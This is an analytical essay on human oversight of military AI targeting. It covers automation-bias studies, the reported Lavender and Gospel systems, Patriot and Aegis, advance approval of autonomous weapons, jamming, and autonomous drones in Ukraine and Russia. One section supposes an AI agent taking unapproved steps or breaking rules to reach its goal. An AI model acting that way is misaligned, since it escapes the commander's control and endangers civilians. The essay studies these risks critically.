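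Both figures understate the problem because they include rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could make this mistake. For rounds in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' model gives rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. These rates are still far below the reversal rates in the drone simulation. The chance to check the advice may explain part of the gap, although the two experiments differ in many other ways.

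The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. They rejected correct advice in 44 per cent of the rounds where the AI contradicted them, almost the same as the public's 45 per cent, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Cadets also changed their answers less often than the public whether the adviser was a machine or a person, so some of their resistance to bad advice may be confidence in their own judgement. They had some reason to be confident, since they scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds while the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing. But they changed their answers nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser was well tested.

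Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they did not assign anyone to receive that training, and the two surveys took place three years apart. The cadets were also students taking a twelve-minute survey for a little course credit. The survey design could detect only people following wrong advice, not people who are reassured when a machine gives no warning, as staff reportedly were before the Minab strike.

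In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) allowed more time for trust to develop by having 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre with either a humanoid robot or a human as their adviser. The cadets then faced a written dilemma about how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice in a war. Their adviser recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians to save soldiers. Of the 41 cadets with a robot, 20 moved towards that option, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed their answers again.

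The robot's advice changed cadets' answers about as much as the person's did, even though some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals. With so few participants, the study could have missed a moderate difference. It also had no group that answered twice without advice, so some cadets may have changed their answers just because someone asked them again. Choosing between millions of imaginary deaths is also very different from deciding whether a lorry is a rocket launcher. Still, if people defer to advisers of any kind, machine advice raises a problem of scale, because no human adviser can nominate thousands of targets in a day.

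### Patriot in Iraq, Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

None of these experiments used a fielded targeting system. The evidence from real wars is closer to the actual decision to approve a machine's proposed target, but nobody controlled the conditions, and the armed forces hold most of the records.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American air-defence system Patriot shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate accidents, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid, part of the equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and incoming missiles. The organisation operating Patriot made the error more dangerous by habitually defaulting to automated settings.

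The accidents are strong evidence that trained people at the controls will not always correct a machine. They cannot show how often such crews fail, because when a crew overrules a false alarm there is no accident to investigate. Air defence also gives people unusually little time, so the failure rate may be lower in slower kinds of targeting.

Israel's war in Gaza involved slower decisions, at least in principle. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. He spoke to six unnamed intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war, according to Common Dreams. Lavender identified 37,000 potential targets, according to reporting summarised in Nover's *Israel's lethal AI*. +972 Magazine and Local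 Call had reported earlier on Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, a system that marks buildings and generates targets "almost automatically", according to their report as quoted by The Conversation.

The extract published by Longreads (2024) alleges that, early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or ask why the software had chosen someone. One officer said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp". This officer normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. The army reportedly knew that the system made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. According to Ynetnews, that figure came from checking a random sample of Lavender's results, after which the army approved extensive use.

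At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 17 twelve-hour shifts. If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking that a target was male would remove any women among them but not the men whom the software had wrongly marked. On this account, the reviewers lacked time, independent information and any explanation of the software's choice. They also had little freedom to refuse, since an intelligence officer quoted by Ynetnews recalled constant pressure to supply more targets.

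Some people in Israeli intelligence had already seen human review as an obstacle. Progressive Hub reports that a book published under a pseudonym by the leader of an important Israeli intelligence unit complained of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. Someone with that view would consider a 20-second review an improvement.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this account. They told The Guardian that they do not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. They called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible to be attacked. They added that their directives require analysts to verify independently that each target meets the definitions in international law. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF do not appear to deny using digital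 technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the IDF describe what their directives require, while the officers describe what people did early in the war. Even if Lavender is a database, it has supplied a target nomination when an officer takes a name from it and orders a strike on that person.

Citing a later Washington Post investigation, Kahn and colleagues say that reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably incorrect, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. The 20-second figure is one anonymous officer's description of normal practice. It is credible evidence that some reviews were very short, but it is not a measured average. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the problem lies in the commander's choice of confidence level. A commander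 who accepts a lower level adds people to the list without looking at any of them, and even a careful reviewer then has to apply that standard.

### People also make mistakes without AI

Defenders can reply that these systems should be compared with unaided human targeting, which has a poor record. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output and trusted their own mistaken judgement. A stricter practice of deferring to the system might have saved everyone on board.

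Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, describes a mistake he made in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026). In August 2009 his platoon was 20 hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos accepts that AI might have helped by combining the sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions.

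He nonetheless opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat. A child crouching beside a road might be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier uses the child's behaviour and the context to judge which. Software, he argues, only compares pixels with patterns it has learned. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or over open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. But he thinks the weakness on the ground is structural and that more data and computing power will not fix it.

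This is a persuasive warning about using present systems in a crowded street. The claim that AI can never do the job is harder to support, and in Ramos's own story human judgement failed when several sources agreed. His argument also supports remote approval less than it may seem to, because the judgement he values belongs to a soldier who can see how the child is behaving. A reviewer at headquarters with a single image and 20 seconds has little more to go on than the software does.

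Responsibility is a separate reason to keep a person in the decision. Ramos told his commander immediately that the decision had been his, and no program can answer for a mistake in that way. This reason would hold even if software became more accurate than people, although it does little to protect those who might be hit by mistake.

Military tests suggest that software can outperform people at some planning tasks. In a US Air Force experiment in September 2025, American, British and Canadian personnel took about 19 minutes to draw up courses of action, 48 per cent of which evaluators judged viable. AI tools took less than a minute, and the best of them reached 97 per cent, according to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026).

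The comparison favours the software. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the organisers deliberately put participants under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. The company behind the best tool had also reworked all the briefing data so its software could read it. The Air Force then compared the best machine with typical human performance. The problems involved tasks such as planning an airstrike or rerouting aircraft, so the results cannot show that software is better at telling a fighter from a civilian.

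In an earlier test in the series, the AI plans contained subtle errors, such as the wrong sensor for the weather, according to Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*. A hurried officer will notice an obvious error, such as a plan to send tanks on an air mission, much sooner than a poor choice of sensor. Air University reports that in the second experiment two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One person with an hour to check 6,000 solutions would have 0.6 seconds for each. In practice, she would look only at a handful that the software ranked highest.

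If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, that is a good argument for using it. But it does not support the premise that people still decide about killing, because the better the software's proposals are, the less reason a reviewer has to change them.

### What training and interface changes can achieve

Training is the most obvious remedy for automation bias, and the West Point results give some hope for it. Horowitz and Kahn also found that knowledge of AI helped participants who had done badly in practice. Those with little background used the algorithm's advice correctly about half the time, and those with the most did so nearly 70 per cent of the time. But in both studies, people had acquired their knowledge before taking part. The cadets' training also didn't make them any more willing to accept correct advice, so a course that teaches officers to doubt the machine may leave them rejecting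 its advice when it is right.

Changes to the interface could make a reviewer think before she agrees. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making her deliberate for a time before the recommendation appears, or showing it only when she asks. Such measures reduced overtrust in an earlier experiment by other researchers, but the task there was planning healthy meals. In the drone simulation, participants had as long as they wanted to give their own answer before hearing the robot's, and most still abandoned that answer when the robot disagreed. Committing to a view first is evidently not enough when a reviewer has nothing to check the advice against.

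Helping people to check is more promising. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that the most effective designs encourage users to verify the output independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A second camera angle might therefore help the operator on the supply road more than a paragraph explaining why the software chose the lorry. Even a useful prompt can fail if the organisation rewards speed, as the ignored alerts before the Minab strike suggest.

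Better software can also weaken the check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. In the hypothetical list of vehicles, suppose an upgrade halves the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent, and the reviewer, who used to reject half of the false alarms, now trusts the software so much that she rejects none. The share of valid targets among approved strikes stays at 65 per cent, because she approves as many false alarms as before.

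A larger software upgrade would more than offset the reviewer's inattention. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, nine in ten proposals would be valid even if nobody checked them. But the list would still include ninety-nine harmless vehicles, protected only by a reviewer who had learned from experience that the software is usually right.

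## How far an approval given in advance can stretch

A commander whose reviewers have 43 seconds for each target could stop having them review targets individually. She could instead specify in the evening what a weapon may attack and let it search overnight. Such advance approval is acceptable under the Clancy argument, but the terms of her order determine how much she knows about what the weapon will hit.

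### What the commander settles at dusk

On the supply road, the order might allow the drone to attack any vehicle its software labels a rocket launcher. It may attack only inside a strip ten kilometres long and two kilometres wide, only between nightfall and five in the morning, and no more than twice. It must fly home if fog closes in or the operator recalls it.

The order specifies a target profile (the description the weapon compares with what its sensors detect), an area, a duration, a number of attacks, and conditions for stopping. SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that all existing autonomous weapons let a person set where, when and for how long they operate, and what they may attack. The commander can loosen any of these terms, and the mission will still be pre-approved.

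She could widen the target profile from "rocket launcher" to "military lorry", and then to "any lorry driving without lights". The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from those that become lawful targets only through their use. The first kind stay military all night, but a civilian lorry that an army has requisitioned to carry troops is a target only while it is doing so, and its shape is the same before and after. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to attack soldiers' utility trucks could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

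A larger area includes villages and side roads that the commander may know little about. The longer the approval lasts, the older her information becomes. She may know at dusk that a depot is empty of civilians, but not whether it will be empty at four in the morning. The ICRC holds that an attack with such a weapon begins when a person activates it. She must therefore judge in advance every strike that could follow in that area and period, allowing for foreseeable changes. On this view, a looser order requires her to foresee more, although in practice she would have less information.

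The cap on attacks limits the damage if the profile is wrong. One precedent is the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which exempts a weapon from its ban only if, among other conditions, it contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions and each is designed to engage a single object. Stopping conditions have an older precedent, since states agreed in 1907 that certain naval mines must become harmless when their user loses control of them.

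### From ship guns to radar hunters

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that warships carry as a last defence against missiles. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the final three kilometres in ten seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to approve each shot. Instead, the crew decides when to put the gun in automatic mode. It then detects and fires at fast objects heading for the ship, though the crew can still stop it.

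This is a very narrow advance approval. Hardly anything civilian flies at a warship the way a missile does, the gun covers only the space around the ship, and the crew can see much of what is there. A missile also has nobody on board, and SIPRI notes that even a strict ethical rule requiring a person to reason about every use of force might have an exception for uninhabited military targets such as missiles and rockets. For these reasons, such defences have caused little controversy, even though they select and attack targets by themselves.

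Advance approval can cover more with Aegis, a US Navy combat system that connects a ship's radars and computers to its missiles, than with Phalanx. The crew can approve each engagement or let the system fire automatically at threats that meet preset criteria. Aegis has a much longer reach than Phalanx, and its possible targets include crewed aircraft, which may be flying in the same airspace as civilian airliners. SIPRI reports that armed forces use radar and radio to warn civilian aircraft and ships away from areas where autonomous air defences are active, so safety depends partly on keeping civilians out of the area.

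In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis ship, shot down an Iranian airliner. Aegis had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but the crew took it for a descending fighter. Because people decided to shoot, the disaster is poor evidence against automatic fire. It does show that distinguishing targets at long range in busy airspace is harder than stopping a missile a few seconds from the hull.

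Landmines show that a weapon can be simple and defensive and still be unacceptable. A mine covers only a patch of ground and explodes once. But its target profile may be any footstep, and it may stay active for decades. Those loose limits undid the benefit of the tight ones on area and number of attacks. States tried fencing, monitoring and limits on how long mines stayed active, and most of them then decided in 1997 to ban mines triggered by people.

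Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft with a built-in warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects signals from air-defence radars and dives into the source. The people who launch it choose the search area and the kinds of signal it looks for, but not the particular radar it attacks.

The profile is still fairly narrow, since a military radar is military by nature and few civilian objects transmit a similar signal. But the signal doesn't show who is nearby, so Harpy may be unable to distinguish a radar in open desert from one parked beside a block of flats. The search area can also be much larger than the space around a ship. *Slippery Slope* (2021), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives the range of the smaller Mini Harpy as 100 kilometres. A circle with that radius covers about 31,400 square kilometres, slightly more than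 Belgium. A commander could set a far smaller search area, but the weapon's range does little to require one.

In 2020 SIPRI described loitering munitions as the only real form of offensive autonomous weapon in use, and said that most were meant to operate under human supervision. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for legal limits on autonomous weapons, reported in *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) that production of loitering munitions had expanded greatly. It said that earlier autonomous weapons were mostly defensive, often fixed in place beside their operators, and had fixed target profiles. The ICRC also sees the range of targets and situations broadening. The long and mostly uncontroversial record of ship defences is therefore a weak argument for the newer weapons, which don't meet the conditions under which people accepted those defences.

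### The price of a wider order

A hypothetical calculation shows how much the terms matter. The numbers do not describe any real weapon. Suppose there are five civilian vehicles per square kilometre in the commander's strip, which covers 20 square kilometres, and the software mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a rocket launcher. Then

expected wrongful attacks = density of civilian vehicles × area × false-match probability = 5 × 20 × 0.01 = 1.

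Doubling the area doubles the result. Because the three quantities multiply, loosening several terms at once quickly makes the order much more dangerous.

| Order | Civilian vehicles per km² | Area in km² | False-match probability | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 5 | 20 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Twice the area | 5 | 40 | 0.01 | 2 |
| Busier road | 25 | 20 | 0.01 | 5 |
| Looser target profile | 5 | 20 | 0.05 | 5 |
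| All three changes | 25 | 40 | 0.05 | 50 |

The calculation assumes that the drone examines every civilian vehicle once, attacks every one that matches, and never runs out of missiles. It also assumes that the error rate measured in tests holds on this road. If new traffic replaces the original hundred vehicles twice during the night, the drone examines 300 vehicles and the expected number of wrongful attacks rises from one to three.

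If the errors are also independent, so that one mistake makes another no more likely, there is about a 37 per cent chance (0.99 multiplied by itself a hundred times) that the night passes without a wrongful attack. In practice the errors may cluster, for example if a building firm sends out ten identical crane lorries and the software mistakes them all for launchers. The long-run average could still be one wrongful attack a night, but most nights would have none and a few would have several. After a week of safe nights, the commander might conclude that her order was sound and extend it.

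Her cap of two attacks helps most where the other terms are loosest. Under the order as written, it reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks only from 1 to about 0.9. With all three changes, it reduces that number from 50 to at most 2. The cap does not make the software better at telling vehicles apart, so the drone could still use both missiles on civilians.

The formula leaves out bystanders hurt in a strike on a real launcher, as well as the military benefit. Doubling the area may double the number of launchers the drone finds, and a commander could argue that the extra risk is worth taking. Whether she is right depends on the standard for acceptable risk. In a 2018 report for CNA, Lawrence Lewis proposed asking whether the machine poses less risk to civilians than a human soldier would. If a human patrol on the same road would wrongly attack two vehicles a night, the order passes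 that test.

The ICRC reads the law more strictly. It considers activating an autonomous weapon against military vehicles such as troop carriers to be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger it. A commander who expects one wrongful attack a night would have trouble arguing that she did not foresee any. Better software would help her under both standards, but under the ICRC's she would also have to keep the weapon away from traffic that could trigger it.

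### Software that learned its target from examples

The calculation depends on the false-match probability, and machine learning makes that number harder to trust. An engineer who programs a weapon to attack a certain radar frequency can state the rule. A system that learned from thousands of pictures of launchers has no simple rule, so its developers have to estimate its error rate through testing, and their estimate is valid for conditions like those in the tests.

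A 2017 SIPRI study found that automatic targeting got rapidly worse as surroundings became more cluttered and the weather deteriorated. Image recognition has since improved, but Maven still had trouble with snow in Ukraine. The American staff using Maven could notice the errors and have the software retrained. A commander who has sent out a drone with nobody checking its targets may not discover such a weakness until after a strike.

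The enemy also has a reason to create unfamiliar conditions, by disguising launchers as lorries or setting out decoys. If the actual probability of a false match is 3 per cent instead of the assumed 1 per cent, the expected number of wrongful attacks triples, even though the commander's order has not changed. A small area and a low cap on the number of attacks are useful partly because they still limit the harm when the estimated error rate is wrong.

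A system that keeps learning from new data after deployment may have changed by the time it attacks, so its certificate may no longer describe it. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, an opinion article by the Islamabad researcher Ayeza Areej, distinguishes these continual-learning systems from static systems, which learn from fixed training data. Most AI systems are static, and testers can measure how they perform before anyone fields them.

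Suppose the drone learns during the night that launchers tend to travel in groups, and becomes more likely to identify grouped vehicles as launchers. At three in the morning it attacks a line of lorries carrying families. The commander's order still reads "rocket launcher", but the software no longer identifies launchers the way it did at dusk. An adversary could encourage this change by feeding the system misleading examples.

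Learning could also make the drone more accurate, for example by teaching it to recognise crane lorries, but the commander cannot tell during the mission whether it has become more or less accurate. The ICRC considers weapons whose functioning can change in this way likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and says that a change affecting how a weapon selects or engages targets requires a new legal review. A less drastic remedy is to freeze the software before each mission and let engineers retrain and retest it afterwards. This would keep much of the benefit of learning if testing kept pace with retraining, which is difficult in a war where engineers update software overnight.

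The danger is mostly in the future. Areej describes recent reports of drones in Ukraine attacking without human involvement, but says the drones were not adapting to battlefield data.

### An agent that chooses its own steps

All the weapons discussed so far have few ways to exceed their orders. Phalanx can fire at the wrong object, but it cannot choose to attack a harbour as the best way to protect the ship. An AI agent, a program that receives a goal and works out its own steps towards it, has more options. If a commander tells an agent to stop rocket launchers from reaching the front, it might propose strikes on the launchers, block a bridge, or interfere with the computers that schedule fuel deliveries. The commander has approved the goal but may never have considered some of these steps.

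The CNA report argued that military AI would not raise this problem soon. According to the report, investigators could assign responsibility for an autonomous weapon's mistakes much as they do for a faulty missile, because applications of AI in war would be narrow and general AI remained distant. That assumption is weaker now that a general-purpose language model works alongside Maven. Such a model is not the superintelligent machine CNA had in mind, and summarising documents is very different from choosing targets. But the model is not a single-purpose tool either, so the report's conclusion does not necessarily apply to agents built on such models.

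An agent could exceed its authority because the easiest way to complete its task lies outside its instructions, even if it has no wish to rebel. Its developers would therefore need to test it in situations where breaking a rule would help it succeed, since it could easily pass a test in which breaking the rule gained it nothing.

For the same reason, a commander should care whether a limit is only an instruction or also restricts what the agent can do. "Do not attack anything west of the river" works only if the agent follows it. An agent with no connection to a weapon cannot fire one, whatever it concludes, unless it finds a way to get connected. An advance approval for an agent would therefore need to specify which systems the agent may use and what actions it may take, as well as the five terms in the drone's order. The longer that list, the harder it is for the person signing it to foresee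 how the permissions could combine.

### Whether setting the terms counts as control

Some argue that a commander who sets good terms in advance has exercised all the control that matters. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) describe a Dutch version of this view, in which commanders exercise meaningful human control (enough understanding of an attack and power over it to answer for it) while planning the attack. CNA similarly holds that humans exercise control throughout the military process, including through rules of engagement, training and the commander's guidance. It argues that a weapon that can distinguish a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but not an insurgent from a villager with a gun, should be certified only for the first task.

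If control means that a person knows what she is authorising, an approval given in advance can provide more of it than a hurried approval of a specific target. A captain who puts Phalanx in automatic mode in open water understands what it will shoot at and has good reason to want it shot down. She has made a more meaningful decision than an officer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a list.

Amoroso and Tamburrini object that control at the planning stage is of little help with targets of opportunity, which nobody has identified by then. They find it deeply problematic to leave a weapon unrestrained among civilians after launch. But they also doubt that one rule could suit both a rocket defence and a weapon that searches a town for targets. Their position fits the examples well, since most of what makes Phalanx acceptable is missing on the supply road.

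The ICRC's proposed limits would turn this difference into rules. It recommends banning autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those designed or used to target people. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. The rules would also limit the area, duration and number of engagements. A person would have to be able to supervise the weapon and deactivate it in time, and where that is not feasible, the weapon would have to destroy or neutralise itself. The ICRC was already recommending similar limits in 2021, as its *Autonomous weapons* shows, but they have not become law.

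Phalanx in an empty stretch of ocean would probably satisfy these rules. Harpy would satisfy the rule on target type, but permission to use it would depend on what surrounded the radars. The order for the supply road is brief and capped at two attacks, but it would fail because the strip contains a hundred civilian vehicles.

The reason for the ban on targeting people is that a person's status can change quickly. A soldier lowering a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one preparing to shoot. Programming the weapon to respect a white flag would not solve this, because the ICRC notes that states disagree on whether the flag means surrender or only a wish to talk. Even human analysts have done badly when they relied on profiles of people. In American "signature strikes" in Pakistan, officials approved attacks on apparent militants based on patterns of evidence, without knowing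 who they were. The strikes inadvertently killed non-combatants, including hostages. CNA considers most fears about military AI exaggerated, but it recommended keeping AI out of such strikes.

These limits would exclude many of the places where commanders most want autonomous weapons, because civilians are almost always present in land wars. A commander might say that if she can't use the drone, she will shell the road with artillery and do more harm. That objection would be serious if artillery were her only alternative, but she might also be able to fly the same drone and have the operator approve each attack. The ICRC argues that the duty to take precautions may require her to choose a weapon that allows someone to intervene, if that is feasible and would reduce the harm to civilians.

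It also maintains that instructions given before an attack are never sufficient precautions on their own, because the law requires commanders to do everything feasible to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. An advance approval can meet that duty better if somebody is watching, but this takes staff. SIPRI cites a formula from research on unarmed robots that calls for one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. An army that adopted advance approvals to save staff would be reluctant to provide that many people.

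The people watching would also have to stay alert. After the Patriot accidents in Iraq, the officer in charge of the batteries described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Even if the operator notices families among the lorries on the supply road in time, she can save them only if her order to stop reaches the drone.

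## What happens when the link to the operator is lost

A remotely piloted drone sends video to its operator and receives commands by radio. An enemy can jam it by transmitting noise on the same frequencies, so that the drone's receiver cannot pick out the operator's signal. A drone waiting for the operator's approval can then no longer receive it, even if the rules require human control.

The link is most likely to fail near the target. A radio signal weakens with roughly the square of the distance, and an attacking drone flies away from its operator and towards the enemy's jammer. If the operator is ten kilometres behind the drone, the jammer is 500 metres ahead of it, and both transmit with equal power, the jamming signal reaches the drone 400 times as strong as the operator's commands. The drone also has to descend to attack, which puts hills, trees and buildings between it and the operator's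 antenna. The operator can then lose the video feed even without jamming.

Designers have to decide in advance what a drone does when it loses contact with its operator. It could fly home, circle until contact returns, continue to a target the operator has already approved, or look for something else to attack. A drone that needs the operator's approval to attack (a human in the loop) won't attack without it, but one that attacks unless the operator objects (a human on the loop) will go ahead. Jamming can therefore remove the human from the decision even if the operator's own side never chose to do so.

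### Holding, re-finding and choosing a target

A drone can resist jamming and still need an operator to select its target, as Outlook India points out in a survey of military AI. News reports nonetheless often describe any drone that can fly through jamming as autonomous. When a drone loses its link, its software may be doing one of three different jobs.

When the link is lost, the software may only hold a course. For example, the operator has marked a lorry on her screen, and the software keeps it in the centre of the camera's view and steers towards it. This is ordinary terminal guidance. The attack stays within the limit of tasks pre-approved by humans, because she approved that specific target and the software only works out how to reach it.

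The operator's approval is less secure if the drone loses sight of the target and has to find it again. If the lorry passes under some trees, the software has to search for a vehicle that resembles it. The approval still applies if the same lorry comes out, but if a similar one comes out first, the drone may attack people whom nobody approved as a target. This risk grows as the search gets longer and wider, so designers can reduce it by making the software search for only a few seconds, close to where the lorry disappeared, and give up if the match is poor.

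A drone that chooses a new target attacks something that fits the target profile but that no person has looked at, which makes the drone an autonomous weapon. Such an attack crosses the limit unless advance approval is enough.

A drone can navigate to a set of coordinates without radio or satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. If it then hits those coordinates, a person has still chosen the place, as with an older cruise missile.

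### How often drones do each job, and how often they hit

The best public figures on hit rates come from CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, which draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10 to 20 per cent to about 70 to 80 per cent, and that an attack often needs only one or two such drones instead of eight or nine.

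These figures are consistent with each other. If each drone succeeds with probability p, an army needs on average 1/p drones for one success, which is between five and ten at the lower rates and fewer than one and a half at the higher ones. But the figures are better read as an estimate of a large improvement than as test results, because some of the people interviewed make or buy this technology, and a successful strike could mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target rather than on a particular point.

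The improvement comes mainly from getting the drone to its target without constant manual control. This is a strong military reason to let drones hold their course through jamming, but it does not show that an army gains anything by letting software choose the target. If an operator selects each target before the link fails, the army can get most of this benefit and still have a human approve each specific attack.

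Drones with such software were still rare in 2024. CSIS reports that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about half of one per cent of the nearly two million drones it built. Production has since grown, and a Pentagon official expected Ukraine to make six to seven million small attack drones in 2026, according to NV's *БПЛА наносят оккупантам 95% потерь на фронте*, a Ukrainian report. The proportion with onboard guidance has probably risen too, but the 2024 figure doesn't show by how much. That figure may also have been too low, because manufacturers sell guidance modules that fit many kinds of drone.

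CSIS's headline figures do not separate tracking a target from finding it again after losing it. Drones appear to choose targets themselves much less often. The Institute for the Study of War (2025), an American research organisation, said that drones with machine learning still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying a target. In August 2026 Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reported that armies had used machine vision on a large scale only to lock on to targets an operator had already chosen.

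A newer class of Ukrainian interceptor works the same way. Outlook India reports that an operator selects an incoming Shahed, a long-range attack drone, and orders the attack, after which the interceptor can guide itself to the target.

Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose targets when Russian jamming prevents human control. The brief news summary gives no numbers. Together, the reports suggest that a person still picks the target in most AI-guided drone attacks, and that the exceptions are so far limited to tests and a few models.

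### Libya in 2020 and the ten drones near Chasiv Yar

Claims that drones have chosen human targets go back to the civil war in Libya. In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 quadcopters were among the weapons used in 2020 against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. The panel described the weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator, but it did not document an attack in which a Kargu-2 had chosen its own victim. The manufacturer denied that the drone selects targets without an operator. No death from an autonomous Kargu-2 attack was ever confirmed, according to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report.

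According to HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο*, reports from Ukraine in 2023 described AI drones that found and struck vehicles without human help, but the reports mentioned no casualties. A more specific claim appeared in an interview New Scientist published on 10 June 2026 with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who had supplied the technology for a test two years earlier.

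He said a military unit programmed ten quadcopters to fly three to five kilometres towards the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, a flight of about ten minutes. The drones then switched to what he called "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched the area and attacked what it found. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck" among the dead and destroyed.

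The unit had decided to do without an operator before the drones reached their search area, so jamming did not cause these attacks. Kokhanovskyy said there was no connection to the drones at all, which meant nobody could watch their video or call them back.

Very little corroborates his account. He was not present at the test, he did not name the unit, and the Ukrainian defence ministry did not answer questions about it, according to Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026). No recording shows the drones hitting anyone. The piloted drones found bodies and a wrecked lorry, but artillery or other drones could have been responsible on such a heavily contested part of the front. The date is also a little odd. Інше ТВ places the test within a Ukrainian counter-offensive, but in mid-2024 the Russians were advancing on Chasiv Yar. A local Ukrainian counter-attack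 would fit, however.

Kokhanovskyy had a commercial reason to advertise what his technology could do. But he was describing something his own government officially forbids, at a press event organised by its embassy. That would be a strange thing to invent, so it is reasonable to believe that a test of this kind took place. The evidence that the drones killed those soldiers is much weaker, and there is no evidence of how well the software distinguished soldiers from other people.

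It is also unclear why the test remained a single trial. According to Главком, Kokhanovskyy blamed the defence ministry's ban on full autonomy in the last stage of an attack, and said officials were discussing with companies whether to relax it. Anthony King, a researcher at the University of Exeter, thinks human control is more effective at this stage of the war. If King is right, armies have a military reason to keep operators for now, but that reason will weaken as the software improves.

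### The V2U and the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

Evidence about Russia's drones comes mostly from wreckage. In June 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence said that Russia's V2U drone could search for and select targets by itself. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that the drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for uses such as robotics, and that Russia flew it in groups of two to about six.

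In *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, Bondar (2026) concludes that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous system. Bondar bases this on Ukrainian analysis of captured V2U drones, which lacked the parts an operator would need to control them, and on the drones' behavior in combat. They flew where communications were impossible, selected targets independently and seemed to coordinate using visual markings. Bondar attributes the shift toward autonomy to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy equipment losses.

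The best-documented deaths followed on 6 July 2026, when Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia. A Molniya, a cheap mass-produced attack drone, killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Early reports put the toll at two dead and nine injured.

The New York Times investigated the attack with the help of Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators. According to Meduza's summary, they explained that people programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station, where its software was supposed to pick out an object. The software had apparently learned to recognise propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, the drone never reached the tanks because it failed to get round a building near the station.

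The investigators relied on four main findings. Each supports part of their explanation but leaves another possibility open.

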